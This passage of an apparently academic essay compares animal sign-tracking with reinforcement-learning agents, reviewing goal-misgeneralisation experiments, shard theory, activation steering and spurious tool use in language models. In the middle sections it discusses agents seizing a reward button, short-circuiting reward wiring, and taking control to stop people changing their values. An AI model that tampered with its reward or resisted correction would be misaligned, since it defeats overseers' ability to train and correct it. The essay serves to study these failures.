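All these failures come from a faulty reward. Sign-tracking rats gnaw on the cue even though experimenters never rewarded them for gnawing, which suggests that an agent might also become attracted to an intermediate state when its reward is correct. There are good reasons to take this possibility seriously, though also to doubt that rats are a close model.

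Artificial agents, like the simulated rats that stored values by object, usually apply what they learn in one situation to others. A neural network uses the same adjustable numbers to evaluate every state, so a correction in one situation also changes its estimates in similar ones. Suppose a key leads to reward in nine rooms out of ten, and the agent can store only one value for "key in view". If it sees the rooms equally often, that value settles near 0.9, and the agent heads for the key in the tenth room too. A network with enough capacity and experience can learn the exception, but it has few chances to do so if the tenth room is rare.

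An artificial agent may also correct its value estimates unevenly, as the rats did for the lever and cup. It learns mostly about the places it visits, and where it goes depends on what it already values. If every rewarded episode in training includes a green door, the agent never learns what the door is worth without the reward behind it.

Rats lose interest in the lever once pellets stop following it, but developers often fix an agent's learned settings when training ends, so the agent can't lose an attraction this way. Some agents can still adapt to what they observe during a task. An outdated estimate that a rat would unlearn in a week could guide a fixed agent for as long as people use it.

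One objection to the analogy is that pigeons' pecking and rats' gnawing draw on feeding behaviour that evolved long before the experiment, while an ordinary reinforcement-learning program has no such behaviour to redirect. Without object values or the approach bonus that Dayan and colleagues added, the program goes straight to the cup. So the fact that many rats visit the lever gives little reason to expect an artificial agent with a different design to make the same detour.

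An agent that keeps learning can also unlearn a useless detour. In the n–c task, each return to n lowers the reward the agent can expect by 0.19, which it can register as a negative prediction error. This correction is reliable but may be weak. With γ at 0.99, the drop is only 0.02, which ordinary randomness in the rewards could easily hide. Some learning methods also strengthen every action in a successful episode, so they may at first strengthen the detour along with the actions that were needed.

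The analogy is therefore strongest for agents that share values widely, train in a narrow range of situations and then stop learning, and weakest for agents that keep learning in the environment where people use them.

### What an agent comes to seek

Researchers disagree about what reinforcement produces in a capable agent. Alex Turner and Quintin Pope think it builds drives towards the sort of thing that preceded reward, rather than towards reward itself. *The Shard Theory of Human Values*, a summary from CHAI, the research centre where Turner was working, illustrates this with friendship. A friend's smile is rewarding, and learning strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as the decision to meet or to tell a joke. Later, when the friend is nearby, these thoughts push the person towards spending time together. Turner and Pope call this kind of context-dependent influence a shard.

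Turner applied similar reasoning to agents trained by model-free methods that directly strengthen the choices leading to reward. Suppose a person presses a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. The robot's computations at that moment concern rubbish and bins, so training strengthens those. The robot may later work out that the button causes the reward, but training has not strengthened any computation aimed at pressing it, so Turner sees no particular reason for the robot to seize the button. Pope added that a robot might still take control of the button to stop people changing its values, rather than to get reward.

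Turner also rejects the argument that because training selects for reward, it must produce reward-seekers. Training selects equally for anything that always accompanies reward. If the goal is the only red object in training, an agent that seeks red things does as well as one that pursues the goal or the reward. Similarly, evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but few people make that their aim.

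In 2025 Steven Byrnes argued that a different kind of agent, one that plans with a model of the world and continues to learn, as a brain does, tends to want salient things that have come just before reward. If pressing a red button triggers the reward, an agent that can see the button will probably want it pressed and may try to take control of it. It need not want to open the wall and short-circuit the wire, even if it understands the wiring perfectly, because it judges that plan by its present values, and only experiencing the short circuit would change them. In the same way, a person can understand how cocaine works without craving it. Once the agent had short-circuited the wire, it would probably want to do so again.

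These two accounts may lead to different predictions about what gains pull for the rubbish-collecting robot. Turner's reasoning suggests rubbish in the bin, while Byrnes's suggests the button, if the robot can see it, because the button press is the last noticeable event before the reward. Both predictions depend on what the agent represents at the time, which nobody can determine from the reward function alone.

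One critic objected that Byrnes's agent would need just the right level of intelligence. A crude agent would be content with a video of the button, a better one would care about the real button, and a slightly better one would follow the wire. Byrnes replied that an agent that keeps learning would lose interest in the video after finding that no reward followed it, but that nothing similar would shift its interest to the wire before it had tried the wire. The answer is fair, but it assumes the agent won't try the wire by accident or out of curiosity.

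Byrnes doesn't find his view reassuring, because the longer such an agent learns, the more closely its desires fit the reward function, including any loopholes. If the designers stop the learning early, its desires depend on the order of its experiences and may extend to new situations in ways nobody intended. He also expects the pull of learned cues to fade when reward no longer follows them, as in extinction, so he thinks early training doesn't necessarily fix an agent's desires permanently.

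Other researchers expect sufficiently capable agents to pursue reward itself. An agent that accurately predicts the future reward from each plan and chooses the plan with the most reward pursues reward by design. Turner limited his main argument to model-free methods, so it doesn't rule out such agents. He also accepts that broad training could favour reward-focused reasoning, since reward may be the only thing that tasks like writing poems and solving mazes have in common. In 2025 he conceded that a language model may already be able to think about reward before its reinforcement learning begins, in which case training could strengthen those thoughts.

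People are the usual counterexample. They plan, yet many would refuse a machine that gave them a lifetime of perfect experiences, because they care about their families or their work. Those who expect reward-seeking reply that people predict future reward badly and are swayed by a few vivid consequences, such as a family's grief. That reply is hard to test because one could explain almost any sacrifice as a poor estimate of future reward.

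If an agent scores plans by the signal it predicts will arrive, short-circuiting the wire will score highly before the agent has ever tried it, whereas it will score nothing if the agent scores plans by how much rubbish it predicts will end up in the bin. The salt-deficient rats' sudden attraction to the salt lever shows that an animal's attractions need not follow its past rewards either. A theory in which drives come only from what preceded reward cannot explain this, so it is incomplete at least for rats.

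### Whether a means can become an end

Philosophers and psychologists distinguish terminal goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which it pursues for what they lead to. In *On the origin of the reward function*, Rigoli (2026) argues that learning can turn instrumental goals into terminal ones. His main evidence is an experiment on rats by Parkinson and colleagues (2005), in which a cue preceded sugar water and the experimenters then paired the sugar with illness. The rats still pressed a lever that produced only the cue, even though it signalled something they had learned to dislike. This is stronger evidence than either the nose-poke test or devaluation alone.

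Rigoli infers that the cue's stored value had become part of the reward function the rats used for planning. As further support, he cites work by Robert Rescorla, who paired one cue with food and then paired a tone with that cue. After Rescorla devalued the food, the animals stopped responding to the first cue but still responded to the tone. A cue's attraction may therefore depend less on the food when more steps separate the two, although nobody has tested whether animals would work to obtain the tone.

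In mathematical terms, Rigoli proposes that animals reward themselves for entering c, as designers do when they add a reward for an agent that enters it. A planner that treats the value of c as reward has a reason to shuttle in and out of c. Extinction limits this shuttling, since each visit to c without the goal lowers c's stored value until going on to the goal becomes the better choice. Rigoli accepts that acquired rewards fade in this way, but suggests that they might return in a new setting, as extinguished responses sometimes do.

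Rigoli argues that evolution permitted this mistake because planning every action through to its final consequences takes too much computation, in hunting as in chess. If money leads to good things in most situations, pursuing money for its own sake saves a lot of thought. Programs that break a task into subgoals save effort in a similar way, but Rigoli points out that a subgoal remains a means, so an agent can drop it when it stops being useful. The pursuit of an acquired end doesn't depend on its usefulness.

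The experiments don't establish that the cue became an end in itself. It kept its value when the sugar lost its own, but an outdated stored value would produce the same result until further experience corrected it. In experiments with the lever, devaluing the reward gave conflicting results, depending on where the rats fell ill and how long they had trained. Rigoli notes that nobody has yet studied whether the length of training matters in the same way when animals work for a cue.

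De Font-Reaulx (2026), in *Evidentialism about Reward*, rejects the choice between means and ends. He argues that explaining new terminal goals by learning leads to a regress, because the learning must aim at something, and terminal goals were supposed to supply that aim. He proposes that the mind always aims at one quantity, which he calls basic value, and that reward signals are evidence about it, much as signals from the eye are evidence about distance. On this view, nothing has terminal or instrumental value outright. A doughnut looks less good once the buyer reads that it contains 600 calories because the buyer now estimates its basic value to be lower, though the buyer's aim is the same.

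De Font-Reaulx concludes that a rational agent of this kind would not tamper with its reward signal, since that would only produce misleading evidence, like an optical illusion. The conclusion holds for an agent that treats the signal as evidence about something else. In the standard mathematics of reinforcement learning, the reward is both the teaching signal and the target, so designers or training would have to separate the two. His mathematics also allows for lasting error. If basic value is healthy eating but the signal responds to sugar, learning will not converge on the right values. An agent could then pursue sweet things indefinitely without sweetness becoming a new end for it.

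These disputes affect what an AI should learn from people. Butlin (2021), in *AI alignment and human reward*, points out that people value things through their desires and preferences and, if they learn by reinforcement, through their reward functions. He examines the proposal that AI agents should learn and promote what human reward functions favour. An assistant that did this might avoid mistaking Alice's means for her ends if her reward function favoured health and pleasant tastes but not vegetables. But if Rigoli is right, years of eating vegetables for her health could have added them to her reward function, and the assistant would then be right to serve them even if she disliked them at first.

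## What trained artificial agents have shown

The tests that separate attraction from prediction in animals can also be applied to a trained network. The easiest to pass requires only that the network go to an intermediate object that has become useless. A stricter test is whether it keeps going to the object when contact reduces its reward, as under an omission schedule. Another is whether it learns a new action just to obtain the object, as the rats did when they poked their noses into a hole to bring out the lever.

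The last two tests mean what they mean in animals only if training continues, and experimenters usually stop it before they test a network.

### More keys than chests

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes the experiment closest to the rat's lever. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent stays competent in a new setting but pursues something other than what its designers rewarded. The agent in this experiment moved through mazes that contained keys and chests. It picked up any key it reached, and reaching a chest while holding a key opened the chest and used up the key. Only opening chests earned reward. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth fetching, but the test mazes had twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless.

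The trained agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest. The game also displays pictures of the agent's collected keys in the top right corner of the screen. Occasionally the agent spent the rest of an episode trying to collect these pictures while a chest was still unopened.

This meets the first criterion, and the agent had never been rewarded for collecting keys. By contrast, the game-playing agent that Marklund and colleagues describe at the top of a ladder was rewarded for being there by its learned reward function. The second criterion is hardly tested, because collecting an unneeded key mostly takes time. With the discount factor of 0.999 that Langosco and colleagues used, a detour of 20 steps lowers the value of a chest by only 2 per cent. Chasing the pictures forfeits more reward, but the agent had stopped learning by then. Nobody gave the agent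 a new action that produced a key.

Langosco and colleagues describe the key-collecting as routine but do not report how often it happened. They show that the agent earned much less in the test than in training, but this gap is hard to interpret because the scarcer object limits what an agent can earn. Keys were scarcer in training, and chests were scarcer in the test.

### The coin and the end of the level

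In another of their experiments, an agent ran through levels of a video game called CoinRun to reach a coin worth 10 points. The coin was always at the right-hand end. When the experimenters moved it to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran on to the end.

The end of the level had always coincided with reward, and the agent still went there when doing so earned nothing, so this behavior also meets the first criterion. But the end is a place, and the coin the agent passed was the reward itself. A closer animal parallel would be a rat that waits at the usual cup while its pellet lies in view elsewhere.

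In *CoinRun*, an agent that runs to the right will hit some coins by accident. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) found that their trained agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of 50,000 test levels, while a simple program that only ran and jumped to the right got it in 55.50 per cent. They attribute the difference to the trained agent's skill at avoiding hazards, and they show it jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it. Langosco and colleagues instead compared their agent with how often an agent would miss an invisible coin, and found that theirs missed the visible coin slightly less often. The coin may therefore still have attracted the agent a little. Armstrong's team was promoting its company's own remedy, which raised the figure to 71.70 per cent, so even an agent trained to pursue the coin fell well short of 100.

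Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of training levels greatly reduced the agent's attraction to the end of the level. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins scattered over the last fifth of the level later went to coins anywhere.

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) explain mathematically why rare exceptions may not be enough. Suppose each level's return lies between 0 and 1, and pursuing the proxy is wrong in one training level out of 100. An agent that always pursues the proxy loses at most 0.01 on average, so training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible score can leave it unchanged. The proof shows only that this can happen, and the 2 per cent result shows that training sometimes does better. Their remedy is to keep choosing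 training levels where the agent falls furthest short of the return it could have earned. In their experiments this made agents more likely to pursue the intended goal, though not in every case.

The training method in the coin experiment uses two parts, a critic that estimates the value of each situation and an actor that chooses the moves. The critic gave high values to the end of the level whether or not the coin was there. Langosco and colleagues then made the end wall permeable. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, so an agent drawn to high values should have stopped there or come back, but the actor ran on through the wall all 114 times. A high stored value does not attract an agent unless something in its design turns value into approach, as the bonus does in the model of the pecking pigeon.

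### Cheese, corner and the inside of a network

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze, and these too went to the corner when the cheese was elsewhere. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, examined one of these agents, a network trained with the cheese anywhere in the top right five-by-five squares. They ran it in 5,239 mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner diverged, and it reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent of them.

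Three distances in the maze predicted with 82.4 per cent accuracy whether the network would go for the cheese. The network was more likely to do so when the cheese was near in a straight line, even when the walking distance was the same. Similarly, Köhler's dogs ran straight at food that was close.

About halfway through, the network has 128 grids of numbers, and in 11 of them high numbers mark the cheese's location. Mini and colleagues replaced these 11 grids with grids from another maze. This changed the network's most likely move at the fork in 40 per cent of cases when the cheese was somewhere else in the other maze, and in 11 per cent when it was in the same place. Raising just one of the 32,768 numbers in the 128 grids often sent the network towards a spot with no cheese.

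The researchers could also change the network's pull toward the cheese and its pull toward the corner separately. When they subtracted the difference between the network's activity with and without cheese in the maze, it went for the cheese much less. Adding a similar pattern for the corner made it go to the corner more, and both changes worked when applied at the same time. But adding the cheese pattern did not make the network seek cheese more, and subtracting the corner pattern did not keep it away from the corner. Each pattern therefore changed behavior in only one direction, unlike κ in the salt experiments, which can raise or lower a cue's pull.

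This is good evidence that the network's path depends on an internal marker of where the cheese is, which rules out a memorised route. It is weaker evidence about acquired attraction, because the network had been rewarded for reaching the cheese all along.

### An attraction or a habit

The agent that collects useless keys may treat keys as worth obtaining, or it may have learned a rule such as "if there is a key in view, go to it", which was right in every training maze. The rule would produce the same behaviour even if the agent assigned no worth to keys. The agent also tries to collect the pictures of keys, which suggests that the look of a key attracts it wherever the key is, but a rule about key-shaped things would have the same effect.

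Langosco and colleagues propose a statistical method for judging whether an agent is pursuing a goal or reacting by a fixed rule to whatever is in front of it. The method compares how probable the agent's path is under each explanation. In a simple grid, it gave a probability of 0.9999 that a path to the goal's old position came from a goal-directed agent, and 0.07 for a path that mostly wandered. But the researchers constructed these paths themselves, and they acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments. The method also can't show whether an agent pursues the key for its own sake or for the chest.

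A version of the nose-poke test would be more informative. The experimenters could add a switch that makes a key appear, remove the chests, and let training continue. If the agent learned to press the switch, an old rule for approaching keys could not explain it, because the agent had never seen the switch before. The result would show that the key can reward a new action. An agent with a critic would probably learn to press at first, then press less as the critic learns that no chest follows. It would be interesting to measure how long the pressing lasts, compared with pressing a switch that produces an object unrelated to chests.

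No one appears to have published an omission or devaluation test of an acquired attraction in a trained network, although both would be fairly simple to run with keys and chests. For omission, the agent could start each maze with one key, and picking up another would lock the chests. Training would continue under this rule, and in a comparison maze the extra keys would have no effect. An ordinary agent would probably learn to leave the keys alone, because training increases reward and each extra key would reduce it. If the agent still collected them after long training, habit would be a poor explanation.

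To devalue the chests, the experimenters could train the agent for a while in mazes without keys, where chests open by themselves and reduce its reward. They would then stop the training and bring back the keys. If the agent still pursued the keys, this would show that their pull doesn't depend on the chests' current value. As with the rats, however, an outdated stored value would produce the same behavior.

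### What an agent keeps from an earlier goal

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied whether agents still pursue an old goal after training on a new one. Their agents learned to reach an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze, and most then trained on a second object. Brown and Young trained 108 agents without distracting objects, tested each with 276 pairs of objects, 100 times per pair, and recorded which object it reached first.

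Features of the first goal still attracted the agents after the second stage, even when the second goal lacked them. When the two goals shared a feature, that feature became more attractive than the second stage alone would have made it, and the second goal's new feature gained much less attraction than usual.

Brown and Young explain this with a formula inspired by the Rescorla–Wagner model. In the formula's simplest form, training raises the values of the goal's features equally until they add up to a fixed total. Suppose the total is 4 and an agent trains first on a red diamond, then on a red cross.

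| Feature | After the red diamond | After the red cross as well | After the red cross alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Diamond | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Cross | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The cross gains only 1 because red already supplies half of the required total. This closely resembles blocking in animals, where a light gains little value if a tone already predicts the food. The full formula also lets some features gain value faster than others. Shape usually influenced these agents more than colour did, but an agent that Langosco and colleagues had trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89 per cent of the time. It is therefore hard to predict which feature of an object will become attractive.

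The diamond keeps its value of 2 because no diamond appears in the second stage, so the agent can't learn that diamonds are no longer rewarded. Similarly, a rat learns nothing about the lever while in its home cage. This lasting attraction meets the first criterion, but it isn't resistance to extinction. Testing for that would require the old goal to be present and unrewarded during the second stage. Brown and Young also trained each agent only once, so some differences between individual agents may be due to chance.

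### Agents with built-in cue values

Some engineers add Pavlovian attraction to agents on purpose. In *Human-Inspired Pavlovian and Instrumental Learning for Autonomous Agents Navigation*, Shan, Guidi and colleagues (2026) simulate four agents that search a grid of 24 by 36 squares for a radio transmitter. "Gates", such as doors, lead to places with a clear signal and serve as good cues. Areas without GPS, where agents are unsure of their own position, serve as bad ones. An agent scores each possible move like this:

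score = Q + βB

Q is the learned worth of the move, β is the weight of the cues (set to 1), and B is the Pavlovian bias. B equals the size of the current state's Pavlovian value, and is positive if the move enters a gate from an area without a clear signal and negative if it enters an area without GPS. For all other moves, B is 0. If one move has a Q of 5 and another has a Q of 4 but enters a gate, a Pavlovian value of 3 raises the second score to 7, and the agent will usually go through the gate. The bias has to differ between moves because adding the same amount to every score would not change the choice.

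Averaged over 40 runs, agents with this bias needed fewer episodes to become competent. The version that also planned ahead settled fastest, after about 200 episodes, and stayed well away from the areas without GPS. *A Cognitive Framework for Autonomous Agents* (Guidi, Shan and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gain in 60 runs of a related design.

Neither paper reports a test of harmful attraction. The useful gates always led towards the transmitter, so approaching them was a good idea throughout. Shan and colleagues also assumed that the agents had already learned what the cues meant, and they paid an agent 8 each time it entered a gate from an area without a clear signal. With their discount factor of 0.98, an agent that stepped in and out of a gate for ever would collect

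8 / (1 − 0.98²) ≈ 202

Finding the transmitter earns a reward of only 100. The calculation ignores small penalties and the chance that the other agents end the search, but it suggests that the design contains the trap that shaping rewards can create. The trained agents that Guidi and colleagues show avoided it and finished the task in 31 steps. The experimenters could test whether a gate can mislead the agents by moving the transmitter and leaving the gate's value unchanged. They suggest building sign-tracking and goal-tracking agents in future work, which would be a good time to run this test.

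### Language models that search for no reason

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Tool Use*, looked for a related effect in a language model that could search the web or run Python code. They trained it by reinforcement on 500 factual questions, where searching helps, and 500 mathematics problems, where code helps. Only a correct final answer earned reward. In each training run, every factual question came with the same irrelevant text. They then attached this text to mathematics problems.

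| Text that had accompanied factual questions | Search rate on harder mathematics, with and without the text | Search rate on school mathematics, with and without the text |
|---|---|---|
| A label like a web-index entry | 22.6% and 2.7% | 40.1% and 0.9% |
| An instruction on formatting the answer | 23.4% and 1.7% | 9.5% and 0.0% |
| The label "reference" | 9.5% and 1.8% | 21.3% and 1.2% |

In models trained without these cues, the same text raised searching by less than 2 percentage points. So training with the cues had made the text strongly influence searching, even though searching was useless for the problem.

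The effect depended on what the model had learned and on what the text meant. Over training, its accuracy rose from about 45 to 75 per cent on factual questions but hardly changed in mathematics. Labels that suggested programming did not produce a comparable rise in needless use of Python when attached to mathematics problems. When Yang and colleagues attached these labels to factual questions, needless searching rose by at most 3.5 points. A label that already suggests searching evidently becomes a trigger for it much more easily than one that suggests programming, just as a lever attracts rats more easily than a tone does.

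Searching carried over to problems where it brought no reward. This fits the first criterion only loosely, because the model did not seek the label. The label triggered an action that had worked in its presence, which habit explains well. The behavior of Estes's rats is harder to explain by habit, because they pressed more during a tone that had never accompanied pressing.

Yang and colleagues also trained models with a penalty of 0.5 for each search or use of code that a second language model judged unnecessary. The search rate on mathematics problems with the cue then stayed at or below 0.3 per cent, with no general loss of accuracy. This resembles an omission schedule because the response reduces the reward. But the penalty applied during the training that would otherwise have created the habit, so the result shows how to prevent the habit, not how long an established one would last.

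These results leave open whether a model can become attached to a graded signal such as passing tests. If a model earns reward whenever its code passes, its pursuit of passes during training doesn't show whether it has become attracted to passing itself. To find out, experimenters would have to give it new tasks in which passing earns nothing and the instructions ask for something else, then see whether it still tries to pass the tests. Continuing the training with a penalty for passing would turn this into an omission test.

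The closest thing to a test of new learning in a language model is an experiment proposed in *Do bots feel bad?* (2026). During a conversation, a model would move through a maze of "gold" and "mold" tiles. Whenever it reached a tile, the experimenters would push its internal activity in a direction that may represent good or bad outcomes. They would then stop the pushes and see whether the model did better than one that had never received them. Next they would reverse the pushes. If the model treats them as reward, it should start to seek mold and avoid gold. A positive result would show that the model can learn where to go from an internal signal. To test whether it can also learn from a cue, the experimenters would have to pair a neutral tile with gold and see whether the model learns a new route just to reach that tile.
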